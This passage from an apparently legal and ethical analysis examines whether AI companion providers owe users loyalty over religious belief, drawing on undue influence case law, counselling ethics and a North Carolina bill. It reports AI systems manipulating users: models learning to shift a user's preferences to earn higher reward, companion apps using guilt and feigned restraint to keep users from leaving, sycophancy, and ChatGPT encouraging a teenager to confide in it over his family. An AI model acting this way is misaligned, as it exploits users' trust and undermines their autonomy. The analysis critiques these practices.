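- Designers can infer goals from behaviour, but many different goals fit the same behaviour, and people often want a fiduciary precisely because they cannot act in their own best interests. If she brings up her doubts at midnight, she may want reassurance or a way out.
- They can ask people what they prefer, but the answers are unstable and depend on how they frame the question.
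- They can measure well-being through surveys and facts such as health and employment. These measures may have little to do with the purpose of the particular relationship, and a believer may care more about holiness than about feeling cheerful.

The mathematics they use makes another problem visible. They describe decisions over time with a standard equation:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + β × E(V(s′) | s, a) }

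Here, s is the present situation, a is an action, and r(s, a) is its immediate value to the person. E(V(s′) | s, a) is the expected value of the situation that follows, and β, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later benefits. The designer cannot observe r directly, so the system learns an estimate of it and chooses actions that score well.

The equation treats r, the user's standard, as fixed, but steering someone's deep commitments changes it. Replies that talked the user out of Catholicism could score terribly by her standard in the first month (r₁) and very well by her standard in the eighth (r₈). A provider that judges itself by r₈ can justify any steering that works well enough. If it uses r₁ instead, it must treat every loss of faith as a harm, including one that she reached through her own reading.

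Benthall and Shekman advise against continually relearning people's interests from live use, because the system could manipulate the data it learns from. That advice is sensible for the profit variant, but it would also leave the provider with an outdated picture of a user who had honestly changed her mind. Neither function records how she got from r₁ to r₈, which is what matters. Legislators who write a best-interests duty into law would face the same choice of standard.

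### Purposes that the user authorised

The authorisation meaning avoids much of this difficulty, because it does not require the provider to know what is good for the user. Lange's example is a trustee who manages a fund competently and serves the beneficiary's financial interests, but makes her decisions for her own ideological reasons. He thinks she has breached good faith. This case is harder than that of the trustee who withheld money from a young woman because she had left his church, since here the beneficiary has lost nothing.

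The beneficiary may have grounds for complaint even while the trustee's ideology and the returns favour the same choices. As with the withheld money, nobody gave the trustee the power for ideological purposes. The beneficiary also has no assurance about what the trustee will do when the two conflict.

Lange then imagines a company that revises an AI assistant to push back on users' requests more often, because it believes this is better for them. The company expects engagement to fall and goes ahead anyway. It announces the change in advance and gives its reasons. He checks the duties one by one:

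1. The company has not breached loyalty, because the change goes against its commercial interest.
2. It has not breached care, because there is no pattern of harm that it has ignored.
3. It has not breached candour, because it told users what it was doing and why.
4. It has breached good faith, because it replaced the assistant people had chosen with its own idea of how they should use one. For some users, the change also overrides instructions they had set themselves.

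For Lange, this holds even if the company is right about what is good for its users. The welfare variant is very similar if it begins with an update. Suppose the provider emails its users in month five to say that the companion will now help them question beliefs that make them feel guilty. The Catholic user has had fair notice, and the provider means well, but she never gave the provider authority over what she believes.

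Under the duty, Lange still allows a company to change its product to comply with the law, prevent abuse, or protect children and third parties, as long as that is the real reason. He wants a stronger justification for changes based on the company's own view of users' welfare and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose. A "challenge my beliefs" setting that stayed off until she turned it on would make the welfare variant much more like the invitation variant.

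The example is complicated by Lange's view that a flattering assistant breaches candour, because the same update could both stop flattery and make an assistant push back more. The best way to distinguish the two effects is probably to ask what was wrong before the update. If the companion used to praise every argument the user made for her faith, including one with a plain historical error, the provider should fix that. If the update also makes the companion hint that adults outgrow religion, the provider has done more than correct the flattery.

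### A companion built with a creed

Lange applies the duty of good faith only once a user signs up. A company may design an assistant with almost any character, because users then choose the system as it is. It could therefore sell an openly atheist companion that tries to talk believers out of their religion, or an openly Catholic one that tries to keep them in it.

If a user knowingly chooses a companion meant to influence her moral or religious beliefs, that influence breaches very little of the duty of loyalty. She authorised the purpose, and a provider that states its mission at the start has at least disclosed its interest in the outcome. Whether the companion serves her best interests is less settled, because Benthall and Shekman hold that a user's consent does not by itself fulfil a fiduciary's duty. Still, adults join churches and sceptics' societies knowing that the other members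 hope to influence them, and a law that prevented them from choosing a companion with the same purpose would be hard to defend.

The disclosure has to cover what the companion does as well as its outlook. From the label "a humanist companion", she would learn its outlook but not that it will bring up the problem of evil every Sunday. If the provider hid the creed from the first day, as in the ideology variant, Lange's exemption for initial design might appear to protect the provider from a charge of breaching good faith. The provider would still have breached candour, which applies from the start of the relationship. The table goes a little further than Lange does, by counting only what she could have known about as authorised.

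Oddly, the exemption can give users of the same companion different rights to object. If the provider adds the creed in March and announces it clearly, a user who joined in January can object, but one who joins in June cannot. This is uncomfortable for the provider, but the provider owes fiduciary duties to each user separately, and only the January user spent months confiding in the old version.

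An openly Catholic companion raises a different problem if its user starts to doubt her faith. She signed up for support in that faith, so at first the companion may reasonably encourage her to stay. Once she says that she wants to think it through without being pushed, she has withdrawn her permission for that encouragement, and having wanted it earlier should not count against her.

### The rule for counsellors

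Counsellors have the same problem with their clients. The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) requires them to be "aware of—and avoid imposing—their own values, attitudes, beliefs, and behaviors" and to seek training in areas where they are at risk of imposing them. The association has been revising the code and planned to put the new version to its board in autumn 2026, according to *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), an article from NBCC, the US certification board for counsellors. What appears to be the draft of the new *ACA Code of Ethics* keeps this rule in the same words.

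Counsellors must also promote their clients' welfare, so the profession has not simply chosen authorisation over best interests. The rule about values limits how they may promote it. If the Catholic user took her anxiety and guilt to a human counsellor, the counsellor could treat the anxiety and ask what she wanted to do about the guilt. With her consent, the counsellor could involve her priest, since the code includes religious leaders among the support networks that may help a client. But a counsellor who privately thought she would be calmer as an atheist and tried to make her one would be imposing values, even if the prediction was correct.

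The American Counseling Association also requires informed consent when a counsellor changes role, for example from evaluating a client to treating her, and the client may refuse. A companion that starts by keeping a user company and later takes on treatment of the user's beliefs has made a similar change. Under the apparent draft, which is stricter, counsellors should avoid changing roles except in exceptional circumstances. This is good support for Lange's view that a well-meant revision needs the user's agreement.

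The counselling profession is in one respect stricter than he is about openly held creeds. Counsellors must explain their approach to clients, and some work from a declared faith. The American Association of Christian Counselors' *Code of Ethics*, for instance, is meant to help its members combine clinical practice with Christian values. But the secular code's rule against imposing values makes no exception for counsellors who announce those values at the first session. Disclosure helps clients decide whether to stay, but it does not permit counsellors to convert them.

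The comparison with counsellors is limited because a counsellor can examine her own values, whereas a companion's relevant values are those its provider trained or instructed it to express. Counselling isn't neutral either. The American Counseling Association lists "promoting social justice" among its core values, and some clients would dispute what that involves. The rule lets counsellors have an outlook, since neither they nor any companion could avoid having one, but forbids them from making it their aim to change the client's. Breaking the code is not necessarily illegal, so a court could treat the code as evidence of good practice, but the code would not by itself establish a fiduciary duty.

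### Whether loyalty becomes flattery

If a provider may not weaken a user's faith without permission, the safest product for the provider might be one that agrees with everything she says. Critics of a loyalty duty could fairly call this a bad result, because a good friend would sometimes disagree with her, and she may want to know when she has made a poor argument.

Lange considers flattery by AI systems disloyal. These systems learn to agree with people partly because human raters reward agreement during training, and a company that earns money from engagement has a further reason to encourage it. Optimising for engagement in this way breaches loyalty. The flattery also breaches candour, because it misleads the user about the quality of her own judgment. Lange doubts that a warning at sign-up would help, since people forget such warnings or assume that the current conversation is an exception.

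Flattery would not protect her faith, because a companion that optimised only for her approval would affirm either her faith or her doubts, depending on the kind of day she was having. Lange warns that, over eight months, such a system could shift a user's preferences towards whatever it can satisfy most easily.

Aguirre and colleagues offer another reply, using an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A man has accidentally scheduled dinner with the secretary-general for the same evening as his twentieth-anniversary dinner with his wife. His AI assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues argue that this is not true loyalty, because a loyal assistant would reflect the man's own values, including his consideration for other people. If he asked for something that seemed to go against his conscience, the assistant could prompt him to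 reconsider and wait for his answer.

A companion could disagree with the Catholic user in the same way. If she were furious with her sister and wanted help writing her a cruel message, it could remind her that she had spent all of Lent trying to forgive her sister. The companion would be opposing what she wants in the moment by appealing to a standard she already holds.

The reply works less well for criticism that comes from outside her commitments. Suppose she says, "I only want encouragement in my faith, please don't argue with me." Under the authorisation meaning, the companion should respect that. It should still answer honestly if she asks whether a miracle story is well attested, because candour covers facts she needs and she has asked for this one. But it would not volunteer the best arguments against God, though a blunt friend sometimes would. This is a real drawback of the authorisation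 meaning, but it seems worth accepting when the friend is a company's product that she talks to every day and she can lift the restriction by asking.

### Whether loyalty licenses paternalism

The opposite objection is that loyalty gives the provider too much power over the user. If the provider must pursue her best interests even when she has misjudged them, it can override her in the name of loyalty, and the welfare variant then counts as good service.

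Richards and Hartzog accept that every duty of loyalty is somewhat paternalistic, because these duties exist to protect vulnerable people. They expect open clashes between the duty and users' wishes to be rare online, since people seldom have a clear and informed wish about how a company should handle their data. An email service that keeps deleted messages for a few days in case someone deleted them by mistake is acting paternalistically, and hardly anyone minds.

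That defence is convincing for deleted emails but weak for religion, because the Catholic user does have a clear wish about whether to keep her faith and has been telling the companion about it for eight months. Limiting the duty to what she has exposed does not help much either. The more she confides about her religion, the more of it becomes the provider's responsibility, so the most open users would face the most interference.

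A better defence separates a person's ends from her means. Benthall and Shekman discuss an argument that a fiduciary may have to correct people's inconsistent choices over time. Many people, for example, would pay more to avoid a one-day delay today than the same delay a year from now. An adviser could keep the client's goals (r in the equation) and recommend what she would choose if she were more patient (a larger β). For the Catholic user, who resolves every evening to pray in the morning and then sleeps in, this might be a reminder to pray. The companion is a little bossy, but it is helping her do what she has already resolved to do. Even patience isn't entirely neutral, since some believers think it right to give their money away and trust God for tomorrow.

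An assistant that loosens a user's faith because it makes her unhappy is replacing her goals. Lange argues that concern for her welfare does not justify this without her authorisation. He recognises that the company would have to judge whether a user is unable to see what is happening to her or simply has different preferences, and he suggests that independent reviewers with no commercial interest could check that judgment.

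Critics of such a strict rule could point to cases of serious harm. Suppose the user is fasting so severely that she has begun to faint. A companion that stayed silent out of respect for her religion would be failing her. But it can tell her that the fasting is dangerous, urge her to see a doctor, and mention that the Church excuses the sick from its fasts. It can do all this without arguing against Catholicism, and the Church's exemption may persuade her more than anything else it could say.

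Some cases are harder to divide. If she is miserable because she believes that she is damned, the companion could ask whether she wants to talk about that belief, and could suggest a priest or a therapist. If she says no, the authorisation meaning requires it to leave the belief alone, though she may stay unhappy. A best-interests duty based on mental health might relieve her misery, but only by letting a company decide which of its users' religious beliefs are bad for them. The suffering this might prevent does not seem to justify giving a company that power, though someone who has watched a person live with such a belief could reasonably disagree.

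### Steering, answering, informing and disagreeing

A rule against steering would be useless if it caught every reply that made someone less religious. Suppose the user is reading the Gospels and notices that the accounts of Easter morning differ. The companion could respond in several ways:

| Conduct | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Giving her what she asked for | She asks who went to the tomb, and it tells her that Mark names three women and John names only Mary Magdalene |
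| Informing | Telling her something she needs to judge the matter, whichever way it cuts | It adds that Christian scholars have long known about the differences and have proposed explanations |
| Disagreeing | Openly stating a contrary view with reasons, and leaving her to decide | She insists that the accounts match exactly, and it explains why it thinks they don't |
| Steering | Choosing what to tell her because it will move her towards a result that someone else has picked | It brings the passage up again before Mass, because the passage upset her last time and the provider wants her to doubt |

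Any of these could weaken her faith. The provider can also use the first three to steer her. A companion that always selects the fact most damaging to Catholicism is steering her, even if every answer is accurate.

Treating opposing beliefs alike is useful evidence of a companion's loyalty, but a poor definition of it. If an atheist drifting towards Catholicism asked for the case for staying an atheist, the companion would give him an equally strong one in the invitation variant, but not in the ideology variant, where the provider cares which side wins. The profit variant can also pass this test. A companion that unsettles Catholics and atheists alike, because unsettled people chat longer, treats them equally while steering them all towards doubt. The definition of loyalty therefore has to depend on what governs the choice of replies, and whether the user chose it.

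Influence can also be unintended. A provider might train a companion on text that happens to be sceptical about religion and never notice that devout users are drifting away from their faith. This is not steering, because nobody chose the result, though the duty of care may require the provider to look for it. Lange holds that relying on a flawed measure of users' interests becomes disloyal when a company knows about the flaw and leaves it alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. By the same reasoning, a provider that discovers the drift and lets it continue because doubtful users stay longer is steering users for profit.

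## Users who depend on a companion, and the law of undue influence

If loyalty means keeping to purposes the user has authorised, she decides what may influence her beliefs. That protects her only if she could realistically say no. A user is dependent when she relies on the companion so much that she would find it hard to leave or resist it. After eight months of daily conversation, dependence could weaken her authorisation in several ways. She might ask for the case against Catholicism because the companion has spent months making her doubt. She might switch on a "challenge my beliefs" setting because the companion suggested it and she didn't want to disappoint it. If she then leaves the Church and says she is glad, the provider could present this as proof that it served her well.

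### How a system can gain by changing its user

Later approval is especially weak evidence, for a reason that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. As he is now, Bob would score being shown one at −100. Once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would score the same thing at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0, and that the system earns whatever score Bob gives at the time:

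| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Bob alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 | +200 |

Over n steps, the second row adds up to 100 × (n − 2), so changing Bob is worthwhile whenever there are more than two steps. The same four steps would score −400 by his original standard and +400 by his later one.

The system can learn to lead Bob to believe in conspiracies even if nobody at the company wants it to. Training it on people's reactions as they happen is enough, and Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems do roughly this when they learn from clicks. A companion trained this way could upset the Catholic user for a month and then earn her approval for years as the only one who understands her doubts.

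Scoring everything by the user's original standard has its own problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's standards should count. Each one either allows influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system would often have to do nothing.

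They also point out that the same numbers can describe a welcome change, such as Bob coming to love exercise after hating it.

### Evidence that users become dependent

Users' reactions when a provider changes their companion are some of the best evidence of attachment. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could access sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay for all users. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika's Reddit communities in the weeks before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and the total number of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%).

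People were posting four times as much overall, so the share of negative posts is more informative than the number. That share rose by about 11 percentage points, while it had hardly moved in the same weeks of 2022. But people who post about Replika on Reddit are probably among its most attached users, as are the 101 users in the team's first survey. Those 101 users rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, though less so than with a close relative.

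The team also ran an experiment in which 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update that either made their companion cold towards them or changed nothing. Those who imagined the cold companion rated how much they would mourn at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for the others. If the company let users go back to the old version, the figure for the cold update fell to 39 but was still well above 8.

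None of this shows whether ordinary use creates dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text or one of two voice styles with personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

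Participants who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher on emotional dependence, even after the team adjusted for their starting levels. However, participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so something else in their lives could explain both the heavier use and the loneliness. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Average dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

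Another result from this trial bears more directly on consent. Participants said at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that among people assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned non-personal topics, neither preference changed much. Because the topics were randomly assigned, the conversations probably caused the shift, though what people say they prefer may not match what they do.

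Oddly, when Fang and colleagues controlled for time spent, the group with personal topics scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than the group with open-ended topics. So people can become more eager to confide in an AI without scoring as more dependent on it, and a provider that tracked only one of these measures could miss a change in the other.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Yet people felt sadder when conversations with the warmer versions ended, by about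 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health. In the profit variant, this finding undermines the defence that the user must be benefiting because she keeps coming back.

Some companions also make it harder to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps, using a language model to play the user. Replies from five of the apps used guilt, hints of something interesting to come, or pretend physical restraint to keep the user from leaving. On average, these tactics appeared in 37.4% of those apps' replies to goodbyes, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. They never appeared on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, so a company can evidently build a companion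 without them.

The team then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for fifteen minutes and say goodbye. Participants sent an average of 0.23 more messages after a neutral reply, and 3.6 more after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, and enjoyment did not. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Guilt made no difference, but it may matter more for people who have known a chatbot for longer than fifteen minutes.

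Guilt may matter more in a longer relationship. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that apps which simulate their own distress engage the user's urge to look after someone as well as her need for comfort, and that both make it harder for her to leave. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him.

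In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), Lange calls users' resulting position displaced vulnerability. The user opens up within the conversation, but the company that controls what happens next is outside it and doesn't answer to her there. The company's design also helped create the vulnerability.

Together, the studies make it likely that some users become strongly attached, and that a month of ordinary use can change whom people want to confide in. They don't show how many users would find it hard to leave, and none of them measured whether dependent users give up moral or religious beliefs more easily.

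### Undue influence, step by step

English courts have long dealt with a similar problem about gifts. Someone may willingly give away her savings because a person she trusts has too much power over her. Under the doctrine of undue influence, courts set aside gifts and contracts obtained by abusing another's trust or dependence. They look at "how the intention was produced", as Lord Eldon put it in 1807.

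The modern test comes from the House of Lords in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided a group of cases about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Hill (2025), in *Undue Influence*, still lists it among the leading authorities. Lord Nicholls distinguished two forms of undue influence. Actual undue influence involves overt pressure, such as unlawful threats, and the claimant has to prove it. Lawyers call the other form presumed undue influence, because the claimant can get help from an inference:

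1. She shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party had gained power over her. For some relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law takes this influence for granted and the other party may not dispute it.
2. She shows a transaction that calls for explanation, because the relationship and ordinary motives don't readily account for it. A birthday present to a parent would not qualify, but giving a parent nearly everything she owns would.
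3. The court then infers that the other party abused its influence, unless that party can explain the transaction. The worse the deal was for her, the better the explanation has to be.
4. The other party can rebut the inference by showing that she acted freely, usually because she had independent advice.

Even when a person has had advice, the court has to decide whether it freed her from the other person's influence. Lord Nicholls observed that she may understand exactly what she is doing and still be acting under that influence.

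The other party doesn't need to have been dishonest, either. In *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, as Estates Gazette reports it, the recipient of a gift stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. She still lost, because courts intervene in these cases as a matter of public policy, to stop influence from disadvantaging the person under it.

### Allcard v Skinner

The leading English case on religious influence is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), which Allen (2022) recounts in detail. In 1868 a clergyman introduced Miss Allcard to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood in London. Her wealthy father died the same year and left her property. She formally joined in 1870 and came to be bound by a vow of poverty and a rule of obedience. From 1871 she gave the Mother Superior large sums of money and railway stock.

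The rules barred her from seeking outside advice without the Superior's consent. When she said she wanted to leave, the Superior told her she was bound to the sisterhood for life. She left in 1879, became a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 sued to get her property back.

The first judge, Kekewich, ruled against her because she had known about the sisterhood's vows and rules before she joined, and had taken advice from her brother, a barrister. The Court of Appeal thought this put too much weight on her circumstances when she joined. Lord Justice Bowen said the court should examine her condition when she made the gifts, while she was living under the rule of obedience and could not freely consult anyone. The judges accepted that nobody had pressed her to join or stay in the religious life, and that the Superior had not used the gifts for personal gain. Even so, the Superior could not rebut the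 presumption of undue influence.

Miss Allcard still lost, because she waited six years after leaving to ask for anything back. Delay can defeat such a claim, since someone who is free to complain and doesn't may appear to have accepted what happened.

The disagreement about timing matters for companions. A provider that relied on what the user accepted at sign-up would be making Kekewich's argument. Under Bowen's approach, a court would look at her situation in month eight, when she had been confiding in the companion for months and might have found it hard to stop.

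Allen also describes an Australian case that went further, *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna* (2002). A Hare Krishna follower gave the founders of a community her family home, worth $87,000, after reading scripture about giving. They told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood the teaching. The judge found undue influence anyway, largely because the gift was so large and unwise. On that reasoning, if the user in the welfare variant had given the provider something, kind motives would not be enough to excuse the provider.

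### The test conversation as a claim of undue influence

| Element | Miss Allcard | The Catholic user |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship of influence | The court presumed it from the religious relationship | She would have to prove it from eight months of conversations |
| Transaction that calls for explanation | Large gifts of money and railway stock | Probably none, unless she has spent far more than a normal subscription |
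| Rebuttal | Failed, because she lacked free access to outside advice | The provider might show that she had talked to a priest or friend and made up her own mind |
| Remedy | Return of property, if she had sued sooner | Perhaps a refund |

She could probably show that she trusted the companion, but it is less certain that a court would count this as trust in the provider, whose name she may barely know. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, point out that the doctrine generally applies to influence between humans, whereas an AI system is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined. The obvious answer is to treat the provider as the party with influence, since it controls the companion and receives the money. That would extend the doctrine only slightly.

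The lack of a transaction is a bigger problem. Paying an ordinary subscription needs no more explanation than a birthday present does. Her loss of faith doesn't call for explanation either, because people often leave churches for ordinary reasons, and a court that found this suspicious in itself would be taking sides on religion.

It would be better to ask the provider to explain its own conduct. Suppose the logs record forty evenings on which the companion brought up doubts about God while the user was talking about something else. In the profit variant, the true explanation is that doubt brought in money, and in the ideology variant it is that the provider wanted converts. Neither explanation would satisfy a court. In the welfare variant, the provider meant well but still imposed a purpose the user had not chosen. In the invitation variant, the user's request is a good explanation, as long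 as it came before the forty evenings rather than resulting from them.

### What a court cannot undo

A court can order the return of property such as railway stock, but it can't restore a user's lost faith. At most, it could make the provider refund her subscription and perhaps delete its data about her.

The doctrine also depends on someone wanting to sue. Miss Allcard sued after she had left the sisterhood. A user whom a companion has steered may be content, like Bob once he has come to enjoy conspiracies, and may find a lawsuit over her old religion absurd. The more completely the companion changes her beliefs, the less likely she is to complain. If she changes her mind years later, the provider will argue that she waited too long.

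Other existing law may not easily fill these gaps. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* describes an analysis of British law in four scenarios, including one where a companion gradually makes its user's politics more intolerant. The analysis found significant legal gaps in all four.

A forward-looking fiduciary duty would apply during the relationship, whether or not there had been a transaction or the user had noticed the influence. The provider would have to watch for signs of dependence and have an acceptable reason for any pattern of replies that pushed users' deep commitments in one direction. A court or regulator could then order the provider to stop before most of its users had lost anything. The duty would apply the central idea of undue influence, that the stronger party has to explain its conduct, to influence over beliefs.

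### Safeguards that grow with dependence

Such a duty could become stricter as users become more dependent. Lange holds that a provider's duties become more demanding as people rely on it more, and the House of Lords asked for a better explanation when the disadvantage was greater. *AI Companions and Family Law* argues that regulation must account for people's drive to form attachments and the vulnerability that follows. A provider might only have to avoid deception in the first week, but by the eighth month it might also have to show that no commercial measure had influenced how the companion talked about religion.

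Dependence is hard to measure. To score users' attachment, a provider would need to analyse their most intimate conversations, and it could use the scores to exploit them. Time spent using the system is a cruder measure but less intrusive. Product labels are a poor guide, because Shi and colleagues found their shift in preferences among people using ordinary ChatGPT. The simplest solution may be to apply the strict standard to anyone who has regularly used a system for personal conversation over some months, without trying to judge how attached they are.

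A rule against waiver would stop the provider from escaping the duty by getting the user to agree. Lange and Marks both reject disclaimers in standard terms, and dependence is a reason to reject some apparently sincere agreements too, because a user who is afraid of losing her companion might agree to anything it proposed. But the rule has to leave room for the invitation variant. She should be able to authorise a particular conversation, such as an evening on the case against Catholicism, but not to release the provider from loyalty in general.

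Outside advice is the law's traditional remedy, but it seems weaker for companions. Shi and colleagues propose regular prompts for users to take the same worries to a friend, relative or professional. For the Catholic user, the companion might suggest talking to her priest and also to someone who has left the Church. Neither would have to approve of her decision, since independent advice is different from independent approval, as an Estates Gazette note on Etridge points out.

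However, dependent users may have nobody to ask. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad about venting to an AI because it felt as though there was no one else. A companion can also discourage people from talking to others. Shi and colleagues cite the Senate testimony of the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had told him that his brother knew only the side of him that Adam let him see, but that it had seen everything. Replies like this should count heavily against a provider, as the rule against outside advice did against the sisterhood in Miss Allcard's case.

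Finally, the law could forbid companions to raise doubts about a user's deep commitments unless the user invites them to. This is the most practical of the four safeguards, because the provider would not need to know how dependent a user was or what was good for her. It would prevent much of the steering in the profit, ideology and welfare variants while still allowing the invitation variant.

The ban should cover attempts to change her commitments in either direction, but not all talk of religion. Forbidding the companion to ask how Mass went would make it a worse companion without making it more loyal. The boundary will sometimes be unclear, because she mentions her faith most days and almost any reply could count as invited. The provider could also steer her by choosing how to answer questions she did ask. So the ban works best as a default, backed by the stricter standard of loyalty for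 cases it misses.

Shi and colleagues would also limit how much a system remembers between emotional conversations, because they think that memory speeds up attachment. The evidence for this is mixed. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model that could draw on earlier chats, and this memory made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found the model. A limit on memory might still be worthwhile because it would stop the companion from bringing up an unanswered prayer from month three when she was wavering in month eight.

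### Whether the safeguards treat adults as incapable

Some people would find this protection insulting. Adults often put themselves under strong influence, for example by entering a convent or marrying someone with firm opinions, and nobody requires their spouse to send them for outside advice. The judges in Allcard v Skinner did not think Miss Allcard was unable to manage her own affairs, and one of them, Lord Justice Bowen, said that people moved by strong religious feeling are free to act on it.

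He answered the objection by saying that the law did not restrict her but was "a fetter placed upon the conscience of the recipient of the gift". Most of the safeguards likewise restrict the company, which might otherwise use a user's attachment to change her mind. That would be wrong even when the user is capable of deciding for herself. The Catholic user may still read atheist books, ask the companion for its best arguments and leave the Church whenever she likes. Unlike a spouse, a provider holds the same kind of conversation with a million other people and rewrites its companion's personality to improve retention.

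The reply is less convincing for the rule against waiver, which does limit what she can agree to. A man whose religion terrifies him might want a companion to keep arguing him out of it, even on days when he begs it to stop. A strict rule would deny him that. A less strict rule could perhaps let him authorise it for a month at a time, after talking to someone outside the relationship, but he would still have less freedom than he wanted. That loss of freedom seems acceptable if few people want such an arrangement and many might drift into one.

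There is also a risk of prejudice. Allen describes how Victorians distrusted religious sisterhoods and accused them of stealing daughters and their money. A modern court could be just as quick to see undue influence in a devout companion and miss it in a secular one. The safeguards should therefore depend on how much the user relies on the companion and how the provider behaves. The same rules should apply whether a companion nudges an anxious atheist towards baptism or a Catholic away from Mass.

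## What proposed loyalty laws would forbid

US legislators have proposed making loyalty a legal duty for AI systems. North Carolina state senator Jim Burgin introduced a bill in March 2025, and a second version in 2026, that would require chatbot providers to act in their users' best interests. In July 2026, US senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill with similar duties for AI agents that shop, bank and post on people's behalf. Neither bill mentions religion or moral belief, so whether they would protect the Catholic user depends on how a court would interpret a few general phrases.

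### North Carolina's duty of loyalty

Burgin's 2026 bill, North Carolina Senate Bill 963 (*AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy*), would cover even small companies. It would apply to anyone who provides a chatbot to people in the state and either earns more than $100,000 a year or has more than 5,000 monthly US users for at least half the year. It probably would not apply to a company that only trains a model and sells access to it, because that company provides no chatbot to users.

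Under section 170-3, a provider may not process data or design its chatbot in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. The section then lists seven narrower duties. The provider must:

- detect and respond to emergencies, such as a user saying that she intends to harm herself
- detect and prevent emotional dependence, if the chatbot offers companionship or humanlike conversation
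- make clear that the chatbot is artificial
- avoid influencing users towards results that are against their best interests
- collect only the information that a legitimate purpose requires
- personalise content in line with users' best interests
- protect users' interests when governments or other outsiders want their data

The bill calls the fourth of these a "duty of loyalty in influence". It forbids designs that "influence trusting parties to achieve particular results that are against the best interests" of those parties, who are in effect the users. The word "results" is not limited to purchases, so a change of belief could count. The duty is close to a ban on steering users, except that a user must also show that the result was against her best interests.

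The bill defines best interests as "those interests affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention" to the platform. A court could use that definition to decide which of her interests count. Her faith probably does, since she has given the companion eight months of attention and spent much of that time talking about God. But if she thinks losing her religion was a disaster and the provider thinks it did her good, the bill gives the court no standard for deciding whether it was good for her.

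### The four variants under S 963

In the profit variant, she may be able to avoid that dispute by arguing that the result the provider wanted was more chatting, and that hours of anxious conversation at midnight were bad for her whatever the truth about God. The duty about dependence would help, because it requires a companion's provider to put her psychological well-being ahead of its interest in engagement. This is the closest S 963 comes to a rule against conflicts of interest. However, if the sceptical replies kept her chatting only ten minutes longer each day and caused no visible distress, the provider might not be liable. Lange's trustee, by contrast, would have been liable, since she breached her duty even though her investment succeeded.

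She cannot avoid the problem this way in the ideology variant. The provider sincerely believes that people are better off without religion, so she would have to persuade a court that this belief is wrong in her case.

The loyalty duties would probably permit the welfare variant. The bill mentions psychological well-being but not a user's own convictions, so a provider could argue that well-being is the kind of interest legislators had in mind. Another part of the bill might still restrict the variant, because it requires a licence for any chatbot that "deals substantially with health information", which includes psychological interventions. To keep the licence, the provider would have to show that its chatbot worked in peer-reviewed controlled trials and compare it with human experts. That would stop a careless provider. But the trials would measure whether people became less anxious, and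 a provider could get good results without a user's permission to change her religion.

The invitation variant should pass. A provider that supplies the case against Catholicism on request has not chosen a result for her.

S 963 does contain a test based on what users have accepted, but it covers only data collection. The information a provider collects must serve a "legitimate purpose", which the bill defines partly by the platform's stated objectives and users' reasonable expectations. If the companion recorded her unanswered prayer to use against her faith, the provider would probably fail this test in the profit, ideology and welfare variants. If the test also covered influence, she could win in all three without proving that her faith was good for her.

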